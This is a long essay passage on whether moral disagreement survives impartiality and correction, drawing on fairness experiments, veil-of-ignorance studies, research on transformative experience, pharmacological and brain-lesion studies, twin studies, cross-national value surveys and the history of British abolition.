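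*Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the rewards of two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more inclined to do so, and beliefs about childhood helped shape the decisions. A parent who thinks that small disappointments prepare a child for life may leave one child with nothing for that child's own good. Everyone was given the same facts about the case, but these did not include facts about how children develop, so the disagreement may have been partly factual.

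### Meritocrats who behave like egalitarians

Spectators who are unsure what caused an inequality may choose equal pay for meritocratic reasons. In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, the researchers told spectators only the probability that performance rather than a coin toss had decided who was paid more. Meritocrats moved towards equal splits when they were uncertain, although some did so much more than others.

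An invented example shows why. A meritocratic spectator thinks that the better of two workers should get all $6. One worker already holds the money, and there is a 50% chance that performance decided this and a 50% chance that a coin flip did. A coin picks the better worker half the time, so the probability that the worker holding the money is the better one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the spectator leaves that worker with $4.50, there is a 25% chance that the better worker gets only $1.50, a shortfall of $4.50. An equal split always leaves the better worker $3 short. A meritocrat who most wants to avoid the worst injustice will therefore divide the money equally, and an observer would take them for an egalitarian.

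The worldwide study told spectators directly what caused the inequality, so this problem should be smaller there. But people who live with rigged examinations and bought promotions may not believe a researcher who tells them that the better worker won. Spectators in these experiments also don't normally learn how much better the winner did, and a meritocrat who imagines a narrow win has more reason to share than one who imagines an easy win. Some people in Bangladesh who appear egalitarian could therefore be meritocrats who doubt that the winner did better, or did much better.

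### How the question affects the answer

Ingrid Telle and Sigve Tjøtta (2023) showed in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* that the number of people who accept inequality depends on how a researcher puts the question. They recruited 206 American spectators and told each about two workers who had both turned down a safe payment of 140 points for a lottery ticket. One worker had won 400 points and the other had won nothing. Half the spectators typed in how many points to transfer, and could type 0. The other half first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who chose to redistribute then typed a number.

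Both groups could bring about the same outcomes, but 12.3% of the first group transferred nothing, compared with 38.0% of the second. Average inequality was 0.42 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, a difference more than half as large as the effect of replacing luck with merit in the worldwide study. Under the method Almås and her colleagues use, about three times as many people in the second group would count as libertarians.

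Some of the first group may not have understood the task. About 12% of them transferred all 400 points, which made the loser the winner, a result that none of the three views of fairness supports. Only 1% of the second group did so. Telle and Tjøtta suggest other explanations. The extra option may have given people a way to avoid a decision that would make them look bad, or more room to think about what they wanted. It may also have made leaving the money alone seem respectable. One spectator explained, "I don't think it's my right to interfere."

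This result casts more doubt on estimates of the percentage of Americans who are libertarians than on comparisons between countries. Such estimates depend partly on how the question was worded, but spectators in all 60 countries saw the same options, including one to leave things as they were. The comparison fails only if people in different countries respond differently to such an option, and the experiment in China and France is evidence that they do.

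### How much difference survives

These objections weaken the Chinese result most. Chinese spectators left lottery winners with far more than Norwegian spectators did, but nobody knows how much of the difference came from a belief that such gains are fair and how much from reluctance to interfere. That reluctance may itself reflect a value, if a person thinks it wrong to take charge of strangers' affairs. In that case the two countries differ in what they value, though not in what they think about luck.

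The contrast between Americans and Norwegians is harder to dismiss, because both peoples live in rich democracies where lotteries and performance pay are familiar, and they treated the cost of redistribution in nearly the same way. The differences among Cornell students are even harder to attribute to culture, since the students read the same words in the same classroom. Moody-Adams herself denied that everyone in a culture agrees. If people who share a language and institutions still divide the same $6 in opposite ways, local meanings can't account for every disagreement.

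That is evidence for descriptive relativism but not proof, because a fundamental disagreement must also survive careful reasoning. The spectators chose quickly, and nobody argued with them. A student who let a lottery winner keep everything might have changed her mind if someone had asked her what the winner had done to earn it.

The experiments provide less evidence about a shared core. Spectators chose how to divide a windfall, and people who disagree about that could still agree that robbing either worker would be wrong. Even libertarians and egalitarians may recognise the same considerations: the loser has nothing, the better worker did more, and a stranger should be slow to take what someone already holds. On that reading, the many people who take intermediate positions are trying to satisfy all of these considerations, while those who hold one of the three views give nearly all the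 weight to one. But the choices fit equally well with some people giving one of these considerations no weight at all. Each spectator made only one choice, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

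## What remains when people set aside their own position

The people who divided a lottery winner's pay in 60 countries had nothing to gain from their choices. In most real disputes people do have something to gain, and a defender of a shared core can argue that this keeps them from agreeing. To test that claim, a researcher has to hold the facts constant and vary what people stand to gain or lose.

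### What a role does to a judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments that they and their colleagues had based on a lawsuit. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each named the settlement they thought a neutral outsider would consider fair, and guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded.

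When students learned their roles before reading the case, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that people in a role evaluate the evidence selectively. A student who expects to play the motorcyclist dwells on the driver's mistakes and by the end sincerely believes the claim is strong. When the experimenters asked for an outsider's view, the students relied on a slanted memory of the case. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when students wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

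These students all had the same goal, which was to guess a number that a judge had already settled on, so some of them were wrong. Self-interest has a similar effect when there is no such number. Kriss and colleagues asked Chinese and American participants in 2011 how the two countries should divide the cost of reducing climate change. Both groups thought the United States should pay more than China, but the Chinese put the American share much further above half than the Americans did.

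### Choosing without knowing who one will be

People find it hard to ignore their own interests when asked to, so some philosophers have imagined choosers who do not know what their interests are. Two people sharing a cake use the same idea when one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter can't reserve the larger piece for herself, so she has a reason to cut the cake evenly.

John Rawls applied the idea to a whole society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people agreeing on principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, they do not know their own social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or psychological dispositions, so none can favour a rule because it suits their position. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device in 1953.

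Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose if they set aside their own position. Suppose two societies each have two places, and a person is equally likely to end up in either one. The places are worth 10 and 2 in society X, and 5 and 4 in society Y. Harsanyi thought a rational chooser would want the highest average and so would pick X, which averages 6 compared with 4.5 for Y. Rawls thought the choosers would make the worst place as good as possible, a rule he called the difference principle, and so would pick Y, where the worst place is worth 4 rather than 2.

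Neither rule favours anyone's own place. The two men differed over how much the worst place should count. Suppose a chooser gives a weight of a to the worst place and 1 − a to the average:

score of X = 2a + 6(1 − a) = 6 − 4a

score of Y = 4a + 4.5(1 − a) = 4.5 − 0.5a

X scores higher if a is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and Y scores higher if a is above it. Not knowing one's place doesn't determine a, so two people behind the veil can disagree in the same way as Ann and Carl.

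The choice also depends on how much the payments add to people's welfare. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, welfare rises with the logarithm of income, and Harsanyi's rule produces a tie, because log 10 + log 2 = log 5 + log 4. If extra money adds even less to the welfare of the rich, Harsanyi would choose Y too.

Rawls's choosers are cautious because they do not know the odds of landing in each place and are choosing for their whole lives. Teng, Wang and Yang discuss a reading in which the choosers protect the worst place because losing basic social goods would harm them so much. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* objects that Rawls's conclusion comes from pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity. An optimist who enjoys gambling could choose X and be just as impartial.

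### What groups of students chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought that philosophers would not settle this by introspection, so they put the question to groups of five students. The students studied four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They could also propose their own. They talked for about 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters used their rule to select an income distribution, randomly assigned each student a place in it and paid them accordingly.

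Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, one chose to maximise the minimum, as Rawls predicted, and ten chose to maximise the average, as Harsanyi predicted. About three in four chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum. This was the most popular choice in Canada, the United States and communist Poland, and researchers later reported similar results from Japan and the Philippines. Only seven of the groups that had to decide unanimously failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock.

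The students had moral and practical reasons for their choices. One who wanted to be rich added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others feared that a high minimum would discourage people from working, or that crime would rise without one. The veil of ignorance hides people's own positions from them, but it doesn't correct any errors in beliefs like these about how others will behave.

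The groups agreed less than these figures suggest, because each also had to decide how high the minimum should be. In one practice problem, the lowest incomes in four distributions were $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $15,000. A minimum of $12,000 would exclude none of them, so a group could get the highest average, as Harsanyi wanted. A minimum of $15,000 would leave only the distribution that Rawls's rule selects. When the groups made their real choices, the average minimum ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 across the three North American universities and was about $19,700 in Warsaw. Only nine Polish groups set one, and they may have had different beliefs about what a family needs. Still, most groups agreed that the worst position matters but isn't all that matters, and they differed over how much it matters, which fits the view that people share values but weigh them differently.

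### Saving more people or helping the worst off

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, applied the veil to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with over 6,000 people. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want for their own sake. Pushing would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. They then judged whether pushing is morally acceptable, and were more likely to say yes than people who had answered only that question.

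Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a real donation and a choice about self-driving cars. In one experiment, a car could save nine pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. To check whether merely thinking about odds and other people's positions explained the effect, the researchers asked a comparison group to imagine a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. This group was less likely than the main group to approve of a car that saves the pedestrians.

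In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman took the findings as further support for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. But the footbridge case can't show whether Harsanyi or Rawls is right, because somebody dies whatever the chooser does. The worst position is equally bad either way, so anyone who wants to live will prefer the better odds.

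During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in the same group tested whether the veil removes bias from a person's own age. They asked Americans whether a doctor may give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived just before, if whoever got it would live to 80. Only 33% of participants aged 60 or over said yes, compared with 62% of those in the same age group who had first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. After this exercise, participants' age no longer made a detectable difference to their moral judgement.

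Age affected what people wanted for themselves behind the veil. With the same even odds, 83% of participants aged 30 or under wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, compared with 62% of those aged 60 or over. The older group was small, and even if the difference is real, it is hard to interpret. Older participants may still have been thinking of their own position, or they may know better than younger ones what life after 65 is worth.

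Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, studied a situation where helping the worst off conflicts with producing the most. In five online experiments, 2,508 people joined groups of four. Each member harvested trees from a separate field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant: collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or help the players in the poorest ones. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others learned this only afterward.

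In four of the five experiments, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst off. In the two largest, the odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose this rule, 72% of those who didn't know would choose it. The researchers found no significant effect when they labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore have contributed to the effect by making people think of fairness.

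Most people behind the veil in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments chose a rule close to Rawls's, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups almost never did. The two sets of people could still have had the same values, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, and neither was the compromise that most of the student groups had preferred.

### Insurance or concern for others

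Someone behind the veil may help the worst off only because they fear being among them. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) concluded from a laboratory experiment that most people want redistribution mainly as insurance against their own bad luck. If so, agreement behind the veil may show only that people have similar attitudes to risk, not that they value one another's welfare.

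Weidinger and colleagues found some evidence against this. In their first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But they explained their choices afterwards, so some explanations may have been rationalisations. In another experiment, the participants knew that the other players were computer programs. Those behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst off, although there was nobody else to be fair to.

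The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by that rule. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their place. However, the extra round was hypothetical. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik, 2006) found that when people's own money was at stake, the vast majority abandoned the norm they had judged fair behind the veil. They may still have thought it fair, since people often fail to live up to their values, but their choices behind the veil were a poor guide to how much they would give up for it.

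### Judges with no stake

Milton Friedman wrote in 1977 that fairness is "strictly in the eye of the beholder", because sellers think a high price is fair and buyers think a low one is. In *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder*, Konow (2009) answered that we should ask people who are neither buying nor selling. Rawls made his choosers impartial by withholding information, whereas Konow proposed giving people with no stake a great deal of it, and expected them to agree more as they learned more.

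In the lawsuit experiments, the students had a side to defend, and the two sides drew different conclusions from the same 27 pages. People with no stake may disagree because they lack facts. Suppose they hear only that a shop has doubled the price of its snow shovels. Some will assume that the owner is exploiting a storm, and others that her supplier charged her more. Telling them which is true removes that reason to disagree. Konow reported questionnaire evidence for a link between impartiality and consensus.

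His proposal explains why disagreements that come from guessing should shrink, but other disagreements may remain. The spectators in the 60-country study also had no stake, and they all heard how the inequality arose, yet they differed greatly over whether a lottery winner should keep the money.

Setting aside self-interest can also reveal a disagreement about fairness that a shared interest had hidden. Two tenants may both support a tax on landlords because it would lower their own bills. When they consider the same tax in a city where neither of them lives, one may still support it while the other decides that landlords are entitled to their rents.

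Different ways of making people impartial lead to different judgements. *Whose impartiality* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) compared people who had a stake but chose behind a veil of ignorance, impartial spectators, and "ideal observers", who had no stake and did not know their own position in society. The ideal observers proposed significantly more equal distributions than the other two groups. Anyone who predicts that impartial people would agree therefore has to say which kind of impartiality they mean, and why it is the right one.

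### Whether impartiality is neutral

The student who played the motorcyclist has his own reason to accept correction, because he was trying to say what a neutral outsider would think, and he failed if his answer depended on his role. A mother who pulls her own child from a fire instead of two children of strangers is not trying to be neutral. If she imagined an equal chance of being any of the three children, she would want a rescuer to save the two. But she thinks being this child's mother gives her a special reason to save him, and the veil of ignorance removes that reason before she deliberates.

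Relationship-centred moralities rely heavily on reasons that depend on a person's ties to others, and shared citizenship may be one such tie. According to Marketplace (2020), one choice Huang and colleagues gave Americans was whether to donate $200 to an American charity or to one that could cure two people of blindness in India. A donor who imagines being any of the possible patients can't give Americans extra weight for being her compatriots. If she believes that citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners, the procedure excludes that belief without showing that it is mistaken.

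Robert Nozick made a similar objection about earnings, holding that people are entitled to what they have fairly acquired, whatever pattern of incomes results. Rawls's choosers select a pattern before anyone has acquired anything, so nobody behind the veil can claim to have earned their share. In each case, critics can argue that impartiality is one value among others. If a researcher removes every value that competes with it and then finds that people agree, the procedure may have produced the agreement.

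Defenders reply that people can endorse special ties from an impartial standpoint. Suppose two parents each have one child and ten hours a week for childcare. An hour with their own parent does a child 3 units of good, and an hour with another adult does 1. If each parent looks after their own child, each child gets 30 units. If each parent splits their time equally between the children, each child gets only 15 + 5 = 20. Someone who might turn out to be either child would want parents to favour their own children.

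The reply is less decisive when there is also an orphan. If each parent spends all ten hours on their own child, the three children get benefits of 30, 30 and 0, an average of 20. If each parent spends four hours on their own child and six on the orphan, all three get 12. Harsanyi's rule selects the first arrangement and Rawls's selects the second. Impartial people may therefore agree that parents can favour their own children and still disagree about how much, which is often what the original argument was about.

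The reply also justifies the tie by its good effects, whereas a parent usually values it for its own sake. A defender can say that children do best with parents who love them unconditionally, so an impartial person should want parents to value the tie for its own sake. This seems right, so the correction need not replace love with calculation. But the defense works less well in the fire, where the mother's choice means that one more person dies. The defender can accept that death as a consequence of having devoted parents, or say that she should have saved the other two. Bernard Williams thought that even moral permission was irrelevant to such a choice, and that a man who saves his wife because he has worked out that morality allows it has had "one thought too many".

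Much of the difficulty comes from confusing having no personal stake in a case with giving everyone in it equal weight. A passer-by with no child in the building has no stake, yet she may think that any mother should save her own child first. She is an impartial spectator because she favours no particular family, but she would have to answer differently if she were choosing for her own sake behind the veil of ignorance. A Confucian and an American liberal can both accept that people judge badly in their own case without giving up a principle. Giving every person equal weight requires more of them, and a defender of the shared core needs an argument for it before calling it the correction of an error.

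The weaker demand is therefore closer to neutral, but it settles fewer disagreements. Two spectators with no stake in the fire can still disagree about whether the mother did right.

Neither demand determines whose interests count. Before people draw lots for places in a society, someone has to list the places. If the list includes only citizens, the choosers have no reason to protect foreigners. Sally might change her mind about abortion if she could turn out to be the fetus, and the Hopi adults might have stopped their children's game if they could have turned out to be one of the birds. But Sally can reply that a fetus doesn't belong on the list, which would return her and Bob to their original argument.

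## Whether values change when beliefs do not

Sally might come to agree with Bob about abortion because she learned something new about how a fetus develops. She might also come to agree with him after carrying a child of her own, although she had known the embryology for years. In the second case, what changed is how much weight she gives to different considerations, not what she believes about the facts. Defenders of a shared core expect people's beliefs to change as their mistakes are corrected, so new beliefs don't trouble them. A change in weights is more threatening, because if weights can shift when people have no mistake to correct, then what people would value after correction depends on when they are asked.

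### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks having a first child can change what a person most wants in ways nobody can assess beforehand. People usually advise prospective parents to imagine life with and without a child and choose whichever seems better. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that choosing on this basis isn't rational.

Paul compares the prospective parent to Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, yet she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it. Until then she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, so she can't put a value on seeing it. Paul thinks that someone who has never held their own newborn is in the same position. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative*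 if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. It is *personally transformative* if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She thinks parenthood is both for most people.

Suppose a woman rates a childless life at 5 and a life with a child at 3, but would rate the life with a child at 9 once she had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Richard Pettigrew's proposal that she combine the values of her present and future selves. If she gives her present self a weight of w, life with a child scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w. The childless life scores 5 whatever w is, assuming she keeps her present values if she stays childless. On this method, she should have the child if w is below 2/3, but neither set of values determines what w should be. L. A. Paul objects that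 the method treats the woman's future self as a different person.

Other philosophers doubt that prospective parents are so ignorant. Elizabeth Harman points out that a person who helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience.

The new mother in Paul's example acquires knowledge and preferences together, so her case doesn't show that values can change on their own. She may have changed her priorities because she learned how good it is to love a child, but that explanation seems incomplete. She now cares far more about her own baby than about the baby next door, who is just as small and helpless, and nothing she has learned makes that baby matter less.

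A defender of the shared core can reply that a new mother always held a conditional value, roughly that any child of hers would come first, and that giving birth satisfied the condition. Many childless people would say this about themselves, but fewer would predict losing interest in a career they had spent twenty years building. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a collaborator, Xie, have been surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to learn whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. To test the defender's reply, a survey would also have to record which changes in their priorities the parents had foreseen.

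### Working towards a value

Paul's parents wait for an experience to change them, but people also change their values deliberately. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, although it still bores her. She can't yet fully grasp the real reason for listening to a symphony, because only someone who loves the music can. Callard says that she acts on a *proleptic* reason, which she knows is a defective version of the reason she hopes to have later. She may promise herself chocolate for sitting through the concert, but she would have failed if she ended up listening only for the chocolate.

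*Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts her account with those in which a person makes one big decision to be changed and the transformation then follows. For Callard, changing is itself something the person does, often over years. She also distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people acquire a taste or habit because it serves something they already value. A banker who studies opera to impress clients, for example, comes to value it only as a means. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard has identified a real phenomenon but objects that her aspirants seem to have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no actual desire for it.

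In Callard's account, a belief does come first, because the student thinks the music is worth enjoying before she enjoys any of it. If she is right, she is discovering a value that was already there. But a recruit to the criminal organisation in Gilbert Harman's example could go through the same steps. He admires the older members, finds his first beating sickening and trains himself until he no longer minds. His progress may feel the same to him as hers does to her. Callard's account explains how a person can work towards a new end, but an observer can't use it to determine whether the person has learned something or only changed.

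### Pills and brain damage

*Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior* (Crockett et al., 2010) tested whether a drug, which gives people no new information, could change their moral judgments. Healthy volunteers took a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the activity of the brain chemical serotonin. The researchers compared its effects with those of a placebo and a second drug that acts mainly on a different brain chemical. After citalopram, people were more likely to say that killing one person to save several was forbidden, but only in dilemmas where the harm was vivid and personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game in which a refusal costs both players their money. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

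The drug may have made the volunteers give more weight to harm, just as a pill might raise Carl's 0.3 to 0.4. The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* discusses another possibility, that serotonin connects the prospect of something unpleasant with holding back from action. A person on citalopram might then refuse to push the man because the drug made them hesitate, without caring any more about him than before.

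*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) measured more directly how much weight people give to harm. Participants chose between less money with fewer painful electric shocks and more money with more shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. University College London, where some of the team worked, reported that people on a placebo gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. People on citalopram gave up about 60p and 73p. Levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger, and people on it gave up about 35p in either case.

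These are large changes for a single dose, and the participants had learned nothing new about electric shocks. But citalopram increased people's aversion to their own pain about as much as their aversion to a stranger's, so it doesn't seem to have altered a specifically moral value. The experiment also didn't repeat the one from 2010, whose finding about killing came from a small sample and needs a direct replication in a larger one.

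Brain damage can have longer-lasting effects. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for emotion. They compared the patients with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. The three groups gave similar answers to dilemmas that didn't involve personally injuring anyone, and all three rejected harming people for selfish reasons. They differed over hard cases, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding. The six patients were much more willing to do it, although their intelligence and knowledge of moral rules were normal.

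Six patients are too few for a precise estimate, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies that found the same pattern in people with frontal damage or a related dementia. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar shift in 20 patients with alcohol dependence, compared with 20 people matched for sex, age and education. The patients knew the prevailing social and moral norms as well as the comparison group did. However, the two groups may have differed before the patients ever drank.

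But someone can know the rules without having all the relevant beliefs. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that prefrontal patients also tend to ignore what a person intended and judge by the outcome alone. It suggests that they can't foresee the effects of their actions or respond to them emotionally. If so, a patient who would smother the baby may not be picturing what it would be like to have done it, which could count as a missing belief.

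### Twins and slow change

Twin studies give another reason to think that people's values have causes besides what they have learned. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, while twins of both types usually share a home. If A is the share of variation due to genes, C the share due to the common home, and E everything else, then the correlations between twins should be roughly

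r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

so that A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)].

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* applied a model of this type to 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs. For cooperativeness, a trait that includes empathy and helpfulness, the correlation was 0.59 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Genes therefore account for 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38 of the variation, the shared home for 0.21, and everything else, including measurement error, for 0.41. The estimate for genes could plausibly range from 0.19 to 0.57. The calculation also assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the trait.

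Cooperativeness is a character trait, not a value, but traits and values are related. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, cite twin studies in which values and personality shared some genetic causes. They added up many small genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, and found that people's totals were related to the overall pattern of their values. Twin studies of political and social attitudes go back decades. *Missing compared to what?* describes one in which Australian twins answered 50 questions designed to measure conservatism, but urges caution about what such studies show.

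There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Genes could influence values through beliefs, for example if an anxious temperament makes the world look more dangerous than it is. The figures also do not measure how far values can change. Differences in height within a population are mostly genetic, yet average heights in many countries rose by several centimetres in the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

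To see whether a person's values change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which used 11 years of data, notes that most research on adults instead compares people of different ages at a single time. Such comparisons can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different period. Most studies that did follow the same people lasted between three months and three years.

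Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed German adults for much longer. One sample was 1,209 highly educated peace activists, questioned over 18 years. The other represented the German population and covered 26 years. People's values kept developing throughout adulthood, though more slowly than in youth, contrary to what most psychologists had thought.

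People's values can change even when a study reports them as "stable". Suppose three people give a displaced family weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ten years later they give it weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation between their earlier and later weights is 1 because they have kept the same order, even though each person's weight has risen by 0.1. A survey that records only what people value also can't show whether they first changed their minds about the facts.

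### Countries moving apart

If most differences in values came from false beliefs, one might expect them to shrink as education and communication spread. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, looked for such a trend in the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. For each question, they calculated each country's average answer and measured the spread of these averages by their standard deviation.

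On 27 of the 40 questions, countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on obedience in children. Initially, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in a child, but in the latest survey the figures were 18% and 49%. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and most of the growing gap was between rich Western countries, which became more tolerant of individual choice, and the rest of the world.

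Because different countries took part at different times, the researchers repeated the analysis with the 33 countries that had supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values in these countries grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no clear change after that. An earlier analysis of 18 countries, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared surveys from 1995–98 and 2010–14 and found a general shift towards the values of rich Western countries, with some convergence in the qualities that parents want in children. The two studies used different countries, questions and periods, so they could both be right. New data should help clarify the trend. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to finish this year, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, and the European Values Study's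 *Survey 2026* started fieldwork in December 2025.

Talhelm (2026) reports in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that spread increased by an average of 28% across all 40 questions. He suggests that wealth sometimes gives people the means to act on values they already had. In China, he reports, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although the country had become vastly richer. With only about 30 provinces, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

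One of his examples can also support the opposite view. The share of people in Hong Kong who said that children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. The two places changed in opposite directions, but the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 5.

If the seed explanation is right, some of the divergence doesn't come from new ends. Poverty would have made people in different countries live in similar ways, and wealth would have let older differences show. This would weaken the case for a shared core, since part of the earlier similarity would have been forced on people, but it wouldn't show that ends change.

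The surveys also don't show that beliefs stayed the same. An Australian parent may care less about obedience because she now believes that strict discipline makes children anxious. Opinions about homosexuality may have changed in some countries because people stopped regarding it as an illness. The survey also samples new people each time, so much of the change could come from younger generations replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026), which combined surveys of 1.14 million people, found that between 58% and 88% of the variation in political attitudes was within countries rather than between them.

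### How Britain turned against slavery

The abolition of slavery is the most familiar change in moral opinion, and historians have studied it closely enough to ask what changed first. Opinion changed quickly in Britain. Few people in public life were campaigning against the slave trade in the early 1780s, but by 1792 Parliament had received more than 500 petitions against it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

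Corrected beliefs explain part of this. Thomas Clarkson travelled around British ports collecting evidence, and campaigners printed a plan of the slave ship *Brooks* that showed hundreds of people packed in rows below deck. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789. Most people in Manchester or York had never seen a slave ship, and many signed petitions soon after learning what happened on one. Clarkson also discredited the claim that the trade was a good training ground for the navy by showing how many sailors died in it.

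The people who knew most about the slave trade weren't the first to condemn it. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", worked on slave ships and was captain of two. He became a committed Christian in 1748, went on making slaving voyages until 1754, and published his attack on the trade only in 1788. By his own account, he had felt no scruples at the time, and no friend had suggested that he should. After 1754 he learned little about the ships that he hadn't already seen.

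Lynn Hunt suggests that sympathy changed. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she argues that eighteenth-century novels taught readers to imagine the inner lives of people unlike themselves, including servants, and that this made equal rights seem obvious. Novels may have helped, but they were not enough. Thomas Jefferson thought Laurence Sterne's sentimental writings were an excellent course in morality, yet he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime.

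Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery out of economic interest, when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and its manufacturers no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about sixty years. If their estimate is roughly right, the national interest can't be the main explanation, though the interests of particular groups may still have mattered.

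Institutions also affected when opinion became law. Christopher Leslie Brown points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons had expressed dislike of slavery long before anyone organised against it. He thinks the American War of Independence gave them a reason to act by making them eager to prove their moral worth. Parliamentary reform in 1832 weakened the planters' political power, and a large revolt in Jamaica had just shown how hard it would be to keep people enslaved. Parliament then paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation, so abolition did not depend on their agreeing that slavery was wrong. Enslaved people in Haiti had freed themselves decades earlier without waiting for their masters' values to change.

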